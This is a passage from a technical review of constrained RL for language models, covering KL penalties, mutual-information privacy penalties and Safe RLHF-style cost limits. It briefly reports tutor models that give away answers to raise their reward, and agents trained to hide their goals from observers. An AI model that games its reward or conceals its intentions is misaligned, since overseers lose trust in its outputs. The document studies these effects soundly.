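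To prevent the collapse, Ye and colleagues leave the answer tokens out of both the reward update and the KL penalty, so training acts directly only on the reasoning. For three models, their method's average score across nine benchmarks was 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points higher than majority voting's, even though they evaluated majority voting at its best checkpoint. Their method also calculates the reward differently, so these gains don't isolate the effect of leaving out the answer tokens.

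### Do KL penalties preserve diversity?

Many problems have several correct answers, and a designer may want the model to keep finding all of them. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large $k$, sometimes below the reference model's level.

By the tilt formula, a KL penalty should help keep correct answers diverse, because two answers that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference. Without the penalty, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores as well as a policy that gives them all. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this with 100 actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. GRPO kept both groups at every positive $\beta$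 they tried.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite side. They trace the loss of diversity to the maximisation of expected reward, because the policy samples a common answer more often and so reinforces it more. For a simple policy with probabilities $p_i$ and advantages $a_i$, gradient training gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j .$$

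If two answers have the same positive advantage, training widens the more common one's lead. The paper argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper's method instead divides each reward by the answer's frequency, so rare correct answers count for more.

Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, so their equation doesn't show that the penalty fails. Training then treats each answer's reward as $r - \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which falls as the answer becomes more likely relative to the reference model. But their experiments show that regularisation can be too weak in practice. In a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one, while their method covered all four.

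Both sides can be right, because the first argument applies to exact optima with exactly equal rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A small bonus for brevity or formatting would be enough to eliminate most correct answers.

The resulting policy also depends on what the network can represent. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it can't reliably match the first token after an arbitrary second one, but it can succeed by repeating a single token. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model would spread its probability over all nine correct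 sequences.

Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, \pi)$, where $p_*$ is the filtered model, penalises a policy for missing correct answers. In the same example, this kept the policy much closer to the filtered model, but the policy was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference. For a network this limited, preserving diversity greatly reduces accuracy.

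More randomness doesn't necessarily improve the final result. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model an entropy bonus for its first 500 training steps, then removed it for another 500. Entropy rose at first, but final accuracy was no better than without the bonus.

### Use in training reasoning models

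Developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. The version of GRPO used to train DeepSeek-R1 includes one, but Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that advocate dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues write that most practical methods include a KL term, while Nicolicioiu and colleagues write that developers don't always use one. These are general remarks that don't give the exact share.

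Where the penalty remains, its coefficient can be very small. Ye and colleagues used 0.005, and Jia and colleagues used 0.001 and 0.005 in a controlled comparison. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the optimal policy at 0.005 fails with probability about $9e^{-200}$. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on the best achievable success rate, although it can still affect which correct answers the policy favours and slow training down.

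Jia and colleagues compared three ratios of reward difference to $\beta$ and found that the smallest, 200, delayed the plateau in accuracy but gave a lower final accuracy than 2,000 or 5,000. They argue for removing the fixed reference, because it ties the policy permanently to an old model, and relying instead on GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Even without an explicit penalty, the policy may stay near its starting point. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that training begins at the reference and rarely runs to convergence, so the number of steps also limits how far the policy moves.

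## How is a limit on information leakage turned into a penalty?

A leakage penalty compares a policy with its own average behaviour, rather than with a fixed reference model as a KL penalty does. This is because an action reveals a secret only if the policy would have acted differently had the secret been different. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, give the example of a program that assigns work shifts with access to employees' medical information. Colleagues who see the rota should not be able to work out who is ill.

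### Mutual information

Write $u$ for the secret and $a$ for the action. The *mutual information* between them is

$$I(a;u) = \sum_{u,a} p(u)\,\pi(a \mid u)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid u)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_u p(u)\,\pi(a \mid u),$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ overall. This is the average KL divergence between how the policy acts given the secret and how it acts in general. It is zero exactly when the policy treats all secrets alike. It can't exceed the entropy of the secret, which is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, for four equally likely secrets.

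By Bayes' rule, the same quantity equals the average of

$$\ln p(u \mid a) - \ln p(u).$$

Here $p(u)$ is the probability an observer assigns to the true secret before seeing the action, and $p(u \mid a)$ is the probability an ideal observer assigns to it afterwards. The ideal observer knows the policy and the environment and has unlimited computing power. A weaker observer starts from the same $p(u)$ but ends with some other belief $b(u \mid a)$. The average of $\ln p(u \mid a) - \ln b(u \mid a)$ is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the weaker observer learns no more on average than the ideal one. A limit on mutual information therefore applies to every observer of the action, however they reason.

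The limit covers only the average leakage. A policy that reveals a secret with four equally likely values in one run out of a thousand, and reveals nothing in the rest, leaks just 0.0014 nats on average, even though the people whose secrets it reveals lose all their privacy.

### Why hiding the secret from the policy is not enough

Cundy and Ermon point out that removing the secret from the policy's input does not prevent leakage when other inputs are correlated with the secret, as postcode is with race.

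Suppose the secret is a fair coin flip, and a variable $x$ agrees with it 90% of the time. The reward is 1 if the action matches $x$ and 0 otherwise. A policy that sees only $x$ will copy it, which leaks 0.37 of the secret's 0.69 nats. The policy would have to ignore $x$ to leak nothing, and would then earn 0.5 on average.

A policy can do better if it also sees the secret, which it needs to cancel the correlation. It always copies $x$ when $x$ and the secret disagree, and copies it with probability $5/9$ when they agree. Its action then matches the secret half the time, so it leaks nothing, but it matches $x$ with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 5/9 = 0.6$.

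Cundy and Ermon tested their method on a version of this problem in which a policy awards food assistance to simulated households, with incomes drawn from census data and race as the secret. The unconstrained policy helped households below the poverty line and refused those above it, which revealed race through its correlation with income. The constrained policy randomised some of its decisions, which removed the leakage without much change to the final distribution of incomes. With only one decision per run, zero leakage is the same as demographic parity, a fairness condition that requires decisions to be statistically independent of a protected trait. Cundy and Ermon caution that it's unclear whether the condition still makes sense as a notion of fairness over a sequence of decisions.

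### Four secrets and one action

A one-step example shows how a leakage penalty shifts the optimum. It has four equally likely secrets and four actions, one for each secret. The matching action gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0.5.

Mutual information is convex in the policy, so the policy loses nothing by treating the four secrets symmetrically. Let $m$ be the probability that it matches, and let it divide the rest equally among the other three actions. Then

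$$J_R = 0.5 + 0.5\,m, \qquad I = \ln 4 + m \ln m + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{3}.$$

Setting the slope of $J_R - \lambda I$ to zero gives

$$0.5 = \lambda \ln\frac{3m}{1-m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{e^{0.5/\lambda}}{e^{0.5/\lambda} + 3}.$$

| λ | Probability of matching | Expected reward | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.990 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.901 | 0.67 |
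| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.738 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.677 | 0.03 |
| No leakage allowed | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |

An observer does best by guessing the secret that matches the action, and this guess is correct with probability $m$. A small leakage in nats can therefore make the policy look safer than it is. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy leaks less than a tenth of the maximum, but the observer guesses correctly 48% of the time instead of 25%.

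The policy changes smoothly with $\lambda$, unlike the policy in the two-action example, because the cost of an action, $\ln\big(\pi(a \mid u)/p(a)\big)$, depends on how often the policy takes it. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the cost is 1.17 nats for the matching action and −1.33 nats for each of the others, which mislead the observer. The difference of 2.5 nats, multiplied by 0.2, equals the extra reward of 0.5 for matching. If the policy matched more often, the difference would grow and the added penalty would exceed the extra reward. With a linear cost, the difference is fixed, so the optimal policy always takes the same action unless the penalized rewards tie exactly.

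As with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of a reference distribution, but the reference is the policy's own average $p(a)$, which changes with the policy. Each leakage budget between 0 and 1.39 nats corresponds to exactly one $\lambda$ and one optimum, so the right coefficient identifies the constrained optimum here.

A budget of zero is the exception, because no finite $\lambda$ reaches it. Slightly increasing $m$ from $0.25$ raises reward in proportion to the increase but leakage only in proportion to the square of the increase, so some matching is always worth the penalty. For a small budget $d$, the best reward is approximately $0.625 + 0.31\sqrt d$, whose slope is infinite at zero. Slater's condition fails because leakage cannot be negative. A designer who needs exactly zero leakage has to restrict the policy directly, for example by making it always choose the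 same action.

### What the observer sees

Cundy and Ermon extend the limit to a sequence of decisions. The state has a sensitive part $u_t$ and a non-sensitive part $x_t$, the policy sees both, and the problem is to maximise total reward subject to

$$I(a_t; u_t) \le \epsilon_t \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

They then subtract $\sum_t \lambda_t\,\big(I(a_t;u_t) - \epsilon_t\big)$ from the expected reward, with a separate multiplier for each step.

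The constraint assumes an observer who sees a single action and wants to know the secret at that moment. The limit has to change for other kinds of observer. In the table, $\tau_a$, $\tau_x$ and $\tau_u$ stand for all the actions, non-sensitive states and secrets in a run, respectively. Each quantity is at least as large as the one above it.

| Quantity | Observer sees | Observer wants to infer |
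|---|---|---|
| $I(a_t; u_t)$ | one action | the secret at that step |
| $I(\tau_a; u_t)$ | all actions | the secret at one step |
| $I(\tau_a; \tau_u)$ | all actions | all the secrets |
| $I(\tau_a, \tau_x; \tau_u)$ | all actions and non-sensitive states | all the secrets |

Limiting the last quantity therefore protects against all four observers, but limiting the first may protect against only one. For example, suppose the secret is a bit $u$, $z$ is an independent random bit, and the action is $u \text{ XOR } z$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The action is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so $I(a;u) = 0$. But anyone who knows $z$ can recover $u$ from the action. If $z$ is part of the non-sensitive state, the first quantity in the table is zero while the last is $\ln 2$, the most that one bit can leak.

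The same trick works across successive actions. If the first action is $z$ and the second is $u \text{ XOR } z$, neither action alone leaks anything, but together they reveal the secret. Leakage can also build up. In the four-secret example at $\lambda = 1$, each action leaks 0.03 nats, so ten actions about the same secret can leak up to 0.27 nats.

Penalizing leakage on only some steps may just delay disclosure. In one of Cundy and Ermon's experiments, a delivery service moves its depot to stay close to a customer whose starting position depends on a secret bit. With a multiplier of 10 on the first step and none afterwards, the policy made the same first move for both groups of customers, although this took the depot further from one group. Its next move then revealed much about the secret.

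### Measuring leakage with a learned observer

Calculating $I(a_t;u_t)$ requires $p(u_t \mid a_t)$, which depends on every non-sensitive state the policy might have been in. In most problems, this has no closed form. Cundy and Ermon instead train a *discriminator*, a model that predicts the secret from the action using samples of the policy's behaviour. If $b(u \mid a)$ is its prediction and $b(u)$ is a second model's prediction without the action, the estimated leakage is the average of

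$$s(a_t,u_t) = \ln b(u_t \mid a_t) - \ln b(u_t).$$

The discriminator is one possible observer, so it can't extract more information than an ideal observer. If $b(u)$ is accurate, errors in the discriminator can only make the estimate of mutual information too low. In theory the limit applies to every observer, but training enforces it only against the discriminator.

To reduce leakage, training needs to know how the estimate changes with the policy's parameters. There are two effects. The policy affects the action at step $t$ directly, and its earlier actions affect which states it is likely to be in by then. Cundy and Ermon's model-based estimator handles the second effect by weighting each earlier action by

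$$\frac{p(\text{next state} \mid \text{state, action})}{p(\text{next state} \mid \text{state})},$$

where the denominator averages over the policy's actions. The designer therefore needs a model of the environment's transition probabilities. They argue that one will often be available in high-stakes settings, and leave open whether a model-free estimator for $I(a_t;u_t)$ exists.

The ordinary policy gradient appears to supply one. For a fixed discriminator, $s(a_t,u_t)$ is a number attached to a state and an action, just like a reward, and the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters $\phi$. The gradient is then

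$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,s(a_t,u_t)\sum_{t' \le t}\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_\phi(a_{t'} \mid x_{t'},u_{t'})\Big],$$

which training can estimate from sampled runs alone. The discriminator should also change as the policy changes, but if it is accurate, this has no first-order effect on the average of $s$.

Cundy and Ermon give a model-free estimator for the largest quantity in the table, $I(\tau_a,\tau_x;\tau_u)$. One discriminator predicts all the secrets from all the actions and non-sensitive states, and its score for the whole run multiplies the gradient of the run's log-probability. However, this quantity can be far larger than the leakage from any one action. Suppose a customer's minority status influences their initial income but nothing later, and a bank's lending policy depends only on income. The initial income already reveals everything an observer of the full run can learn about minority status,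 so the quantity is the same for every such policy, and penalising it gives the bank no reason to prefer one to another.

### Buying a VPN

In their main demonstration, Cundy and Ermon extend the four-secret example to a sequence of ten steps. A virtual assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four mirrors. The secret is which of four IP addresses the owner has. The matching mirror gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0.5. The assistant can also use a step to buy a VPN, which gives no reward at that step but sets every mirror's reward to 0.9 from then on.

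With no penalty, the best policy always uses the matching mirror and earns 10. The best policy that leaks nothing buys the VPN first and then earns $9 \times 0.9 = 8.1$, so the constraint lowers the best return by 1.9. Without the VPN, a policy that ignored the secret would earn 6.25 on average.

The trained policies matched this analysis. The unpenalised policy leaked an average of 1.38 nats per action, out of a maximum of 1.39. The penalised policy bought the VPN at the first step and then used the same mirror every time, which reduced leakage to 0.0047 nats. It learned to change its situation so that the secret no longer mattered, which it could not have done just by adding noise to its choices.

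The paper's main text labels the unpenalised setting $\epsilon_t = 0$ and the penalised one $\epsilon_t = 1$. If these were budgets, they would be reversed, because a budget of zero forbids all leakage. The appendix labels the same settings $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, which makes sense for multipliers, and explains that the multipliers were chosen by trying a few values. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed leakage penalty can produce a private policy, but it doesn't test whether the method can meet a stated budget.

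Cundy and Ermon also compared their policy with one from a differentially private version of Q-learning, which adds noise to the learned values of actions to protect the reward function. Differential privacy limits how much a small change in an algorithm's input can alter the probabilities of its outputs.

| Method | Reward | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information penalty | 8.10 ± 0.01 | 0.004 |
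| Differentially private Q-learning, most noise tested | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 0.11 |

As Cundy and Ermon say, the baseline wasn't designed to hide the owner's address, so the comparison shows that the two kinds of privacy are different, not that one algorithm is better.

### When the discriminator misses the leakage

In another experiment, the policy pushes a particle around a plane and earns more reward the closer it stays to the centre. Random forces keep knocking the particle away. One of its two coordinates is secret, and the discriminator predicts that coordinate as a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the action.

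The penalised policy let the particle drift much further along the secret coordinate and earned less reward. By the discriminator's estimate, leakage fell to zero. When Cundy and Ermon measured leakage with a kernel density estimate, which doesn't assume a Gaussian shape, they found that it rose again later in the run as the distribution of the secret became less Gaussian.

Such an error can be as large as the leakage itself. Suppose the policy pushes left when the secret coordinate is −1 or 1, and right when it is −2, 0 or 2. Given a left push, −1 and 1 are equally likely. Given a right push, −2, 0 and 2 have probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so a Gaussian discriminator makes the same prediction after either push, and the estimated leakage is zero. If the two pushes are equally common, the true leakage is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, because each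 push rules out all the values that go with the other.

Training with the penalty reduces the leakage that the discriminator can detect, but it can leave other leakage unchanged or even increase it. Cundy and Ermon suggest using a more flexible discriminator. A simple further check is to train a new, more powerful discriminator after the policy is finished and use it to measure leakage.

### Hiding a goal

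*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses mutual information to control what an agent reveals about its goal. In the experiments, an agent called Alice knows which of two places holds the reward, and a second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob, on her reward plus or minus a multiple of the information her behaviour carries about the goal. Adding this term trains her to signal the goal, and subtracting it trains her to hide it.

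They tried two measures of how much Alice reveals about her goal $g$. The first, $I(a;g \mid s)$, is the information her action gives an observer who also sees her state $s$. It is the average KL divergence between her policy for the current goal and her average policy over all goals. The second, $I(s;g)$, is for an observer who sees her state but not her actions, and computing it requires counting how often she visits each state under each goal. Cundy and Ermon's observer sees only actions. The secret in their setting can also influence how the environment changes, whereas Alice's goal affects only her reward.

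In a small grid with goals in the top two corners, many routes are equally short. Alice hid her goal without lengthening her route by going straight up for as long as possible before turning. Bob then took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when she signalled it.

In a second task, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She could open either door with a master key, but it took longer to fetch than the key for the right door. With no penalty, she always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied her in almost every episode. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and in those runs Bob beat or tied her much less than half the time. The other runs used the same coefficient, so the difference must come from training, not from the objective.

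Strouse and colleagues also note a disadvantage of preparing for every possible observer. A real observer may have too little computing power to decode much of what Alice reveals. The penalty still counts all of it, so she can give up reward to hide information that nobody would have extracted.

### Tutors that should not give away the answer

Recent work applies leakage penalties to language models, but usually with a simpler measure than mutual information. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor another language model acting as the student. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times. The tutor's reward is the share of correct attempts, minus $\lambda$ if any judge rejects the conversation. The judges are language models prompted to check whether the tutor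 gave away the solution or was unhelpful.

The student can still see the conversation when it attempts the problem, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise the reward is to state the answer. Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations.

| λ | Gain in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Solution given away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
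| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Most of the reduction in leakage comes from the first increase in the penalty weight above zero, which cuts leakage by about 64 percentage points and lowers the solve rate by 5.3 points. Further increases have uneven effects, and leakage is higher at weights of 1.0 and 1.25 than at 0.75. With exact optimization, the penalized cost could not rise as the weight increases. The table reports a different quantity, however, because the penalty also applies to unhelpful conversations and a different model judged leakage in the final test. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain the rest of the unevenness.

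Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that the problem is the reward, because it encourages the tutor to tell the student the answer and the penalty then has to outweigh that incentive. They test the student on a new variant of the problem, with only the student's own messages from the conversation visible. If the tutor states a factual error or hands over the solution, a fixed penalty replaces the whole reward, including any credit for what the student learned.

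As they expected, handing over the solution no longer brought a benefit, but the tutor kept doing it. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the two checks handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the checks. The student's learning gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them. In budget terms, the shadow price of leakage was close to zero, so there was no incentive to reduce or increase it. Any positive penalty should then be enough to eliminate leakage at the exact optimum. The remaining 31% suggests that training fell well short of that optimum, or that the judge in training missed cases that the judge in the final test caught. The comparison used one training run for each version.

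The two papers also show that a leakage rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In the later study, the earlier project's 7-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, although no tutor trained with a positive penalty had exceeded 25.1% in the original study. The rate for the untrained model it started from also rose, from 29.3% to 93%. Most of the difference must therefore come from the later test, which used another judge and longer conversations, and also counted hints that left the student only trivial work. *PEARL* (2026) trains another tutor and also relies on a judge model, which scores control of answer leakage as one of eight criteria, alongside accuracy and emotional support.

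### Assistants that handle private data

An assistant that books a medical appointment has to share the patient's name and perhaps a doctor's referral, but not their full insurance details. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on about 600 synthetic tasks of this kind. Each task lists keywords that the answer needs and keywords that it should leave out. The reward is

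$$\frac{\text{required keywords present}}{\text{required keywords}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{restricted keywords present}}{\text{restricted keywords}},$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments and a reward of −1 for answers in the wrong format.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model raised the share of test answers with no restricted keywords from 46.9% to 75.0%, and the share with every required keyword from 62.5% to 67.2%. On PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark of assistants that use tools, the leakage rate among helpful answers fell from 52.4% to 33.9%.

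Lan and colleagues also varied the weights on the two terms. The table gives the ratio between the weights because, if we ignore the format penalty, only the ratio matters once GRPO normalises the rewards.

| λ | No restricted keywords | All required keywords | PrivacyLens leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 76.6% | 35.7% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 67.2% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 71.9% | 34.1% |
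| 4 | 82.8% | 68.8% | 32.3% |

Making $\lambda$ sixteen times larger reduced leakage on PrivacyLens by only about six percentage points. This may be because $\lambda$ affects which answer earns the most reward only when the model is unsure which keywords are restricted. A model that could always tell would include every required keyword and no restricted one at any positive $\lambda$. If a task has equally many keywords of each kind, the best policy shares an item when the probability that it is restricted is below $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 80% at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 20% at $\lambda = 4$. If the model is confident about most items, including those it gets wrong, moving this threshold changes few answers. The smaller differences in the first two columns may be noise, because the test set had only 73 tasks.

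Matching keywords takes little compute and needs no discriminator, but it can miss leakage that mutual information would capture. An assistant that avoids the word "diabetes" but asks the restaurant to allow time for an insulin injection discloses the diagnosis without penalty. Omissions can also leak information. If the assistant mentions a client's health whenever it is good and says nothing otherwise, the recipient can infer from its silence that something is wrong.

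## What happens when the limited quantity is scored by a learned model?

No list of keywords covers every harmful answer, so developers who want to limit harm usually train a model to score it. This *cost model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a higher score for more harmful answers. The penalty applies to that score, so a policy can stay within the budget and still do more harm than the developers meant to allow.

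### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2023 under the name Safe RLHF. Annotators compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $r$, and the harm comparisons train a cost model $c$. The problem, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write it, is

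$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le 0,$$

where the averages run over prompts $x$ as well as answers $y$. PPO improves the policy on $r - \lambda c$, still with the KL penalty, and the primal-dual update adjusts $\lambda$. Du and colleagues present the average as a compromise. A stricter limit would require $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer the policy can give, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

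Later methods have not clearly outperformed Safe RLHF. Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, scored better than all of Du and colleagues' models on the test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the project's own dataset. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also found that Safe RLHF gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods they compared. Its main disadvantage is that it needs a lot of computing power. It trains three large models, and Beaver-v3 needed eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

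### What a cost score measures

Under the cost model, annotators judge $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Adding the same number to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine which scores count as safe.

To fix the zero point, annotators can also label single answers as safe or unsafe. Du and colleagues assume that annotators call an answer unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the answer's cost. That probability is 27% at a cost of −1, 50% at 0, and 99% at 5. A policy could meet a budget of zero even if annotators called half of its answers unsafe.

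The share of unsafe answers can be higher still, because the scores are log-odds. One answer with a cost of −9 offsets nine answers with a cost of 1, and annotators would call about two thirds of those ten answers unsafe. A policy can therefore offset harmful answers by making some already safe answers even safer. A designer who wants to limit the share of unsafe answers can constrain the average of $\sigma(c)$ instead. This average is still an expectation, so the earlier duality results apply.

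### Primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues avoid training separate reward and cost models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO solves the tilt formula for the reward. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty, then $r$ equals $\beta \ln(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A trained policy therefore implicitly contains a reward model.

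Their method, PD-DPO, first trains $\pi_r$ on the helpfulness comparisons. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the best policy for $r - \lambda c$. Applying the reversed formula to both policies and subtracting cancels the reference model:

$$c(y_1) - c(y_2) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi_\lambda(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi_r(y_2)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2)}\right].$$

The method therefore measures an answer's cost by how much less likely the safer policy makes it. Training adjusts $\pi_\lambda$ until the right-hand side predicts the annotators' harm comparisons. The experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, so at $\lambda = 2$ a cost difference of 1 should change the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

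After each round, annotators label a sample of the policy's answers as safe or unsafe, and the multiplier rises or falls with the estimated average cost. Du and colleagues prove that the reward shortfall and the violation both approach zero as the numbers of rounds, labels and comparisons grow. The theorem assumes that the comparisons follow the model above, that some policy is strictly within budget, that the designer knows an upper bound on the multiplier, and that the comparisons cover the relevant answers well. It applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the last one. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-answer pairs, which is so large for a language model that the bound gives no useful figure in practice.

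The two tested versions differ from the one analysed. One fixes $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the $\lambda = 2$ model and adjusts $\lambda$ for 20 steps, using an existing cost model instead of annotators. The table shows how this adaptive version responded to its budget. The cost column comes from a second cost model from the Safe RLHF project.

| Budget | Average cost | Average reward |
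|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

A looser budget gave higher cost and higher reward, as the monotonicity result predicts. But raising the budget by only 0.005 increased cost by 1.5 and reward by 5.7, and changes that large look more like variation between short training runs than an effect of the budget. The table also can't show whether any run met its limit, because the budget and the cost column refer to different cost models.

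The figures also conflict with the rest of the paper. Du and colleagues chose a budget of 1.495 and report that the adaptive version did better than the fixed ones. But with $\lambda$ fixed at 3, the same two scoring models gave a cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.14, both better than the adaptive version's results at 1.495. The ablation is therefore evidence only about the direction of the effect.

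### Making the last policy converge

Guarantees for an average of many policies don't help a developer who deploys only the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) addresses this by adding a prediction to each round. The method takes a provisional step for the policy and the multiplier, then returns to the starting point and updates each using the other's predicted value. This damps the oscillation between them.

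The last policy and multiplier provably approach their optimal values, and a bound on their combined error shrinks by a constant factor every round. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy is strictly within budget, and the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. It also assumes exact updates over all possible policies. The KL penalty helps by ruling out ties for the best policy.

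The result is weaker for neural networks. The last policy approaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update and on the probability of the least likely answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, that probability can't exceed about $10^{-470}$, so the theorem doesn't establish that the neighbourhood is small.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem much like the two-action example, in which a policy may choose the rewarding action at most 30% of the time. With the same step sizes, the ordinary primal-dual update kept oscillating, while theirs settled at 30%.

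In the language-model version, the prediction affects only the multiplier. If $v_t$ is the violation in round $t$, the update adds $\eta\,(2v_t - v_{t-1})$ to $\ln\lambda$. This can be rewritten as

$$\eta\,v_t + \eta\,(v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

Over many rounds, the first terms add up to a running total of violations, and the second terms cancel in pairs, leaving $\eta$ times the latest violation plus a constant. The rule is therefore a form of the PID control that Stooke and colleagues used, with equal integral and proportional coefficients, applied to $\ln\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$.

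On a 7-billion-parameter model, this version met the safety limit and the ordinary update did not. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the ordinary update unstable, so the test shows that their method tolerates poor settings better, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned primal-dual method. They also evaluated the answers with the same reward and cost models used in training, so the evaluation can't reveal harm that the cost model misses.

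### Applying the multiplier at inference

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the penalty when it answers. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Their method, LARA, scores each answer by $r - \lambda c$ and calculates $\lambda$ in advance.

The calculation is possible without training because the KL penalty gives the dual bound $D(\lambda)$ a closed form:

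$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d .$$

The slope of the dual function with respect to $\lambda$ is $d$ minus the average cost of the tilted policy. The formula uses only averages over the reference model's own answers, so LARA samples 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, scores them once, and finds the best $\lambda$ by bisection. Each step of the search only requires arithmetic on those scores, not a new training run.

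Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, assuming bounded scores, a solution inside the search range, and enough variation in cost among the tilted policy's answers. Their error bound is very loose. If the KL coefficient and the limits on reward, cost and $\lambda$ are all 1, sampling 20 answers per prompt contributes about 345 units of cost to the bound, although an average of costs between −1 and 1 can never be wrong by more than 2.

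The theorem is about the multiplier for the tilted policy, and best-of-N only approximates that policy. The tilted policy depends on $\beta$, but for a given $\lambda$, best-of-N returns the same answer whatever $\beta$ is. Some token-level methods apply the score as the model generates each token. Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a heuristic when it is used with these methods.

They tested best-of-20 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at several budgets. The first three columns below show their results. The last column applies the earlier inequality: reward falls by between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each unit that cost falls. The inequality holds for best-of-N if every row uses the same sampled answers.

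| Budget | λ | Average cost | Reward lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 | – |
| −3.5 | 0.066 | −3.64 | 0 to 0.01 |
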